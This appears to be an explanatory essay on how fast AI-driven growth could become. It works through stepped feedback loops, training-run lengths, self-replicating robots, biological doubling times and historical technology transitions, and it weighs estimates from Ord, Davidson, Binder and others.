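AI software starts from a faster rate. Its efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months, so at 365 times the speed it would double every nine hours. If every turn included a three-month training run, keeping up that pace would require each model to be 2^243 times as efficient as the last, a factor with 74 digits. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate very roughly that software could become a trillion times more efficient before it reached physical limits. Even with much shorter turns, software that doubled in efficiency every nine hours would reach that limit in about 15 days.

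### When shorter turns lead to infinity

Feedback often happens in steps. If a microphone stands 30 metres from a loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Ord uses this example to show that continuous equations usually work well enough, because the steps are too short for anyone to notice. In AI development the steps can last months, so the difference between stepped and continuous growth matters.

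If every turn takes the same time, growth can never reach infinity by any date, because only a finite number of turns fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be extremely fast. Suppose a quantity starts at 2 and each turn adds the square of its current value. It grows to 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and then more than 10 trillion. In the continuous version of this equation, it would become infinite halfway through the first turn.

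In this example the doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays fixed. So neither falling doubling times nor monthly growth rates that rise from 10% to 20% to 30% are a sign that growth is on course to reach infinity in a finite time.

Ord proves that a loop made of separate steps reaches infinity on a finite date only if it meets two conditions:

- The turns get shorter so quickly that an endless number of them fit into a limited time.
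- The gains, added together, eventually exceed any limit.

Turns of 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on meet the condition on time, because they add up to two years. Turns of 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year, 1/4 of a year and so on do not, because their total has no limit, although it takes more than 12,000 turns to reach ten years.

Large gains cannot make up for turns that shorten too slowly. With turns of 1/n years, a loop never reaches infinity, however much it gains each time. With turns of 1/n^1.01 years, which shorten very slightly faster, it can reach infinity even if it gains only 1/n on turn n. (If the first turn lasts a year, this takes about a century.)

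Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI shortened the turns, continue at a fast exponential rate once they could get no shorter, and finally level off. If the proportional gain per turn stays the same, the shortest possible turn limits the compression factor. For a loop that now takes a year, a factor of 365 would require turns of one day. If a turn could take no less than a month, the factor could not exceed 12.

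### Solomonoff's four years

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that speeds up only because its turns get shorter. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI systems take over the research behind it. Once computers are twice as fast, the AI researchers running on them also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Time left until the limit, once it is complete |
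|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 1 year | 1 year |
| 3rd | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5th | 46 days | 46 days |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 1.4 days |
| 21st | 1 minute | 1 minute |

The series adds up to four years. After nine halvings, a doubling takes 1.4 days and progress is 512 times as fast as at the start. The speed-up passes a factor of 365, enough to turn years into days, only in the last three days.

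The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the loop does not need such steady doubling to reach infinity. It still does so if the tenth generation of machines is 100 times as fast as the first, the hundredth 10,000 times, and so on, but not if the tenth is only ten times as fast and the hundredth only 100 times.

Manufacturing would stop the doubling time from halving long before it reached a minute. Faster researchers can design a chip sooner, but a factory still has to make it. If manufacturing takes one month of the original two years and cannot be shortened, every doubling takes at least a month, so progress can be at most 24 times as fast. For progress to be 365 times as fast, everything that AI cannot speed up would have to fit within two days. Ord adds that chips also have physical limits.

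### How long the steps take

Earlier feedback loops had long turns. In a Malthusian economy, better technology produced more inventors only after children grew up, which took about 25 years. Farming increased the number of births per woman but did not make children grow up faster. Industry added a shorter loop, in which machines help make more machines. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) gives one to two years as the usual time to build a factory, though companies have built some very ambitious ones in under a year.

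For AI, the times range from seconds to decades.

| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Human generation | 25 years |
| One harvest to the next | Up to a year |
| Building an ordinary factory | 1 to 2 years |
| Redesigning the software tools around an AI model | Seconds |
| Implementing and testing some improvements to a trained model | A day |
| Training a leading AI model from scratch | 3 months |
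| Starting to print a new chip design | Weeks |
| Printing as many AI chips as already exist | 12 months |
| Building a chip factory | Years |
| Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines | Decades |
| Doubling the number of robots, if robots build them | 1 year (estimate) |
| First results from the main trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine | 15 weeks |

The times for software tools and chip-printing machines come from Ord, and the other AI and chip figures from Davidson and colleagues.

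The shortest loops are unlikely to drive progress alone. A model could redesign its own tools every few seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. In the contest to train a small language model, a run took less than two minutes, yet the best AI model made the training program only about 1.5% faster.

Larger improvements may need a new training run. Developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten that run instead of training a more capable model. Eth and Davidson consider a first run of two months. If each run is 10% shorter than the last, an endless series of runs takes 20 months in total, and about the fortieth lasts one day. If each is 25% shorter, the series takes eight months, and the fifteenth run lasts about a day. Real runs would stop getting shorter at some point, and it is unclear whether software progress could keep accelerating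 while part of each gain went into shortening runs.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow the acceleration. In its central case, software efficiency has to double five times for research to run twice as fast. A sixth doubling is needed to halve the training time as well, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. This assumes that developers shorten their training runs gradually, before AI takes over all the research. If AI takes over the research suddenly, the delay is greater. In one simple simulation, AI capability becomes infinite after 5 months if models need no retraining, 10 months if training runs start at 30 days, and 16 months if they start at 100 days.

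When Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025, effective computing power was doubling about every three months. They find it conceivable that it will one day double every day or so, about 100 times as fast. For software, that pace would rely on improvements that work without a new training run. Once those ran out, the length of training runs would again limit progress. They think AI is very unlikely to go from human level to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days, because computing power is limited and training takes months.

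Biology and medicine have delays that more intelligence cannot remove. Testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years, unless an earlier sign can stand in for the result. Institutions add further delays. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a key American meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results. One possible reason was a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice. If progress were 365 times faster, 15 years of progress at today's pace would happen during that notice period.

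### Robots that build robots

If AI systems could control robots well enough to run factories, factories could produce their own workers. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, but Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots able to build more robots would initially double in about a year. One of their calculations uses American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced new value worth about half as much as its buildings and equipment. At that rate, factories would need two years to produce as much equipment as they already have. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

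Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure from US government tables that record what 402 industries buy from one another. He uses them to calculate how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and most of the output went into making more machines. Physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. The calculation uses 2017 production methods and requires no new inventions.

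These estimates depend on how much output people choose to reinvest. People now consume about four-fifths of it. Binder calculates that if an automated economy reinvested half its output, it would double every 20 months.

The first doubling would also take longer, because the robots and automated factories do not exist yet. Binder expects it to take several years for the whole economy and about four years for electricity. Robot production doubles about every three years, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, and cannot grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of precision gears for robot joints currently limits production to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, 30 times the present output.

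A robot can pay for itself long before robots have replaced all the equipment needed to build it. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour earns back its price in six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar make a similar calculation and get five months. When they add the cost of building new factories quickly, the doubling time rises to one or two years.

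An economy that doubled every year would grow about 15 times as fast as one that doubles every 15 years, which is an enormous change but far less than a factor of 365.

### What flies and rats show

Davidson and Hadshar argue that physical growth could eventually become much faster, because some living things already double in days. At 29°C, a fruit fly develops from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could become about 200 in eight days. The generation time is a week, but the doubling time is about a day because each generation is so much larger than the last. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks. Some bacteria can double in as little as about 500 seconds, according to *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025).

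These examples show that physics allows complex objects to copy themselves quickly. Thermodynamics may not set a general limit on how fast they can do it. In 2013 the physicist Jeremy England derived a minimum for the energy a self-replicating system must dissipate, and many researchers read this as a universal link between dissipation and growth. *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024) argues that no such link can exist.

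But flies only have to make more flies, while an industrial economy has to make machines that can make everything else, including chips that run any program. In the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, one of its authors acknowledges that larger and more sophisticated organisms generally take longer to reproduce. Flies also eat sugar and protein that other organisms have already made, whereas factories have to start with ore.

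Fast reproduction also needs good conditions. In extreme environments, bacteria can take on the order of a thousand years to double, almost a hundred million times as long as the fastest bacteria. Small organisms have a large surface area relative to their volume, which lets them take in materials and shed heat quickly. Tiny machines would lose some of that advantage if they were packed together in a factory.

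However, evolution probably did not find the fastest possible design. Asimov Press' *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division* explains that genome size and the time it takes to build ribosomes, the large structures that make proteins, limit how fast cells divide. Biologists may be able to speed up division by simplifying genomes and ribosomes. Davidson and Hadshar treated animals as an upper bound on the speed of robot growth. After a commenter objected that engineers might do better than evolution, one of the pair agreed that the true limit could be higher or lower.

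Another estimate of the limit is based on how costs fall as production rises. It assumes that the Earth could support a billion times as many humanoid robots as companies have built so far, and that robots get easier to make as their numbers grow. Depending on how quickly costs fall, the final doubling time is a few days, a few hours or less than a second. The last figure is not credible for robots that have to be assembled, and the range is too wide to establish the shortest possible doubling time.

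To grow 365 times as fast as it does now, the world economy would have to double almost three times as fast as a population of rats. Fly populations can grow this fast, so it is physically possible, but that doesn't establish whether people or AI systems could design factories that work this way, or how long it would take.

### Single tasks that already take hours

AI has already made some individual tasks hundreds of times faster. For example, experts had spent two years reviewing HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that was designed to withstand quantum computers and was a candidate for an American standard. Anthropic reports in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, took 60 hours to find an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according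 to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

Two years is about 290 times as long as 60 hours, but that ratio doesn't measure how much faster AI is than people at cryptography. The experts' review lasted two years, and they also had other work during that time. Nobody knows how long they would have needed to find the attack, or whether they would have found it. The case also stands out because the model succeeded, and a fair average would include failed attempts.

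Another example from mathematics is matrix multiplication. Its exponent describes how quickly the number of steps grows as the matrices get larger, and decades of work had reduced it from 3 to about 2.37. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that lowers it to 9/4. The following month it released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Progress was extremely fast, but it is now over because the exponent cannot fall any further.

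Such results speed up AI development only if they help build the next system. Training a model involves many matrix multiplications, but the exponent describes very large matrices and ignores constant factors, so lowering it doesn't necessarily speed up training on today's chips. Breaking HAWK removed a weak candidate but did not improve the next AI model, and cryptographers still have to design and review any replacement. Even when a result is useful, the remaining steps limit how much it speeds up a project.

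### Why large transitions have been slow

*Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* argues that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because earlier technologies did. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, but farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later. Early engines were too heavy for vehicles. Railways at first increased the demand for horses, because people and goods still had to get to and from the stations.

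Electric motors took about fifty years to transform factories. Replacing one large steam engine with one large motor brought little benefit, so factory owners had to give each machine its own motor and then rearrange the building around the flow of work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University also expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades, as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains.

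Several commenters on the article about slow transitions replied that human engineers had to adapt steam engines and motors to each use, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could do much of that work itself. One compared such an AI to an educated immigrant who looks for work and learns on the job, which takes far less time than rebuilding a factory. Another doubted that most immigrants settle into an economy within months.

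Others distinguished between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. An artist may take years to get the most out of new software, but a customer can switch from an artist to an image generator in an evening. One commenter had made that switch for a website's decorative letters. Binder similarly compares the spread of human-level AI to the arrival of skilled workers. He thinks slow adoption would delay rapid growth by a few years but not prevent it.

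The replies are most convincing for work that people already do on computers, where a customer can switch suppliers without building anything. They also depend on an AI that can find and do new work by itself, and the commenters agreed in 2024 that no such AI existed. Even with such an AI, the example of electric motors would apply to physical production. AI engineers might redesign a factory overnight, but building it would still take months or years.
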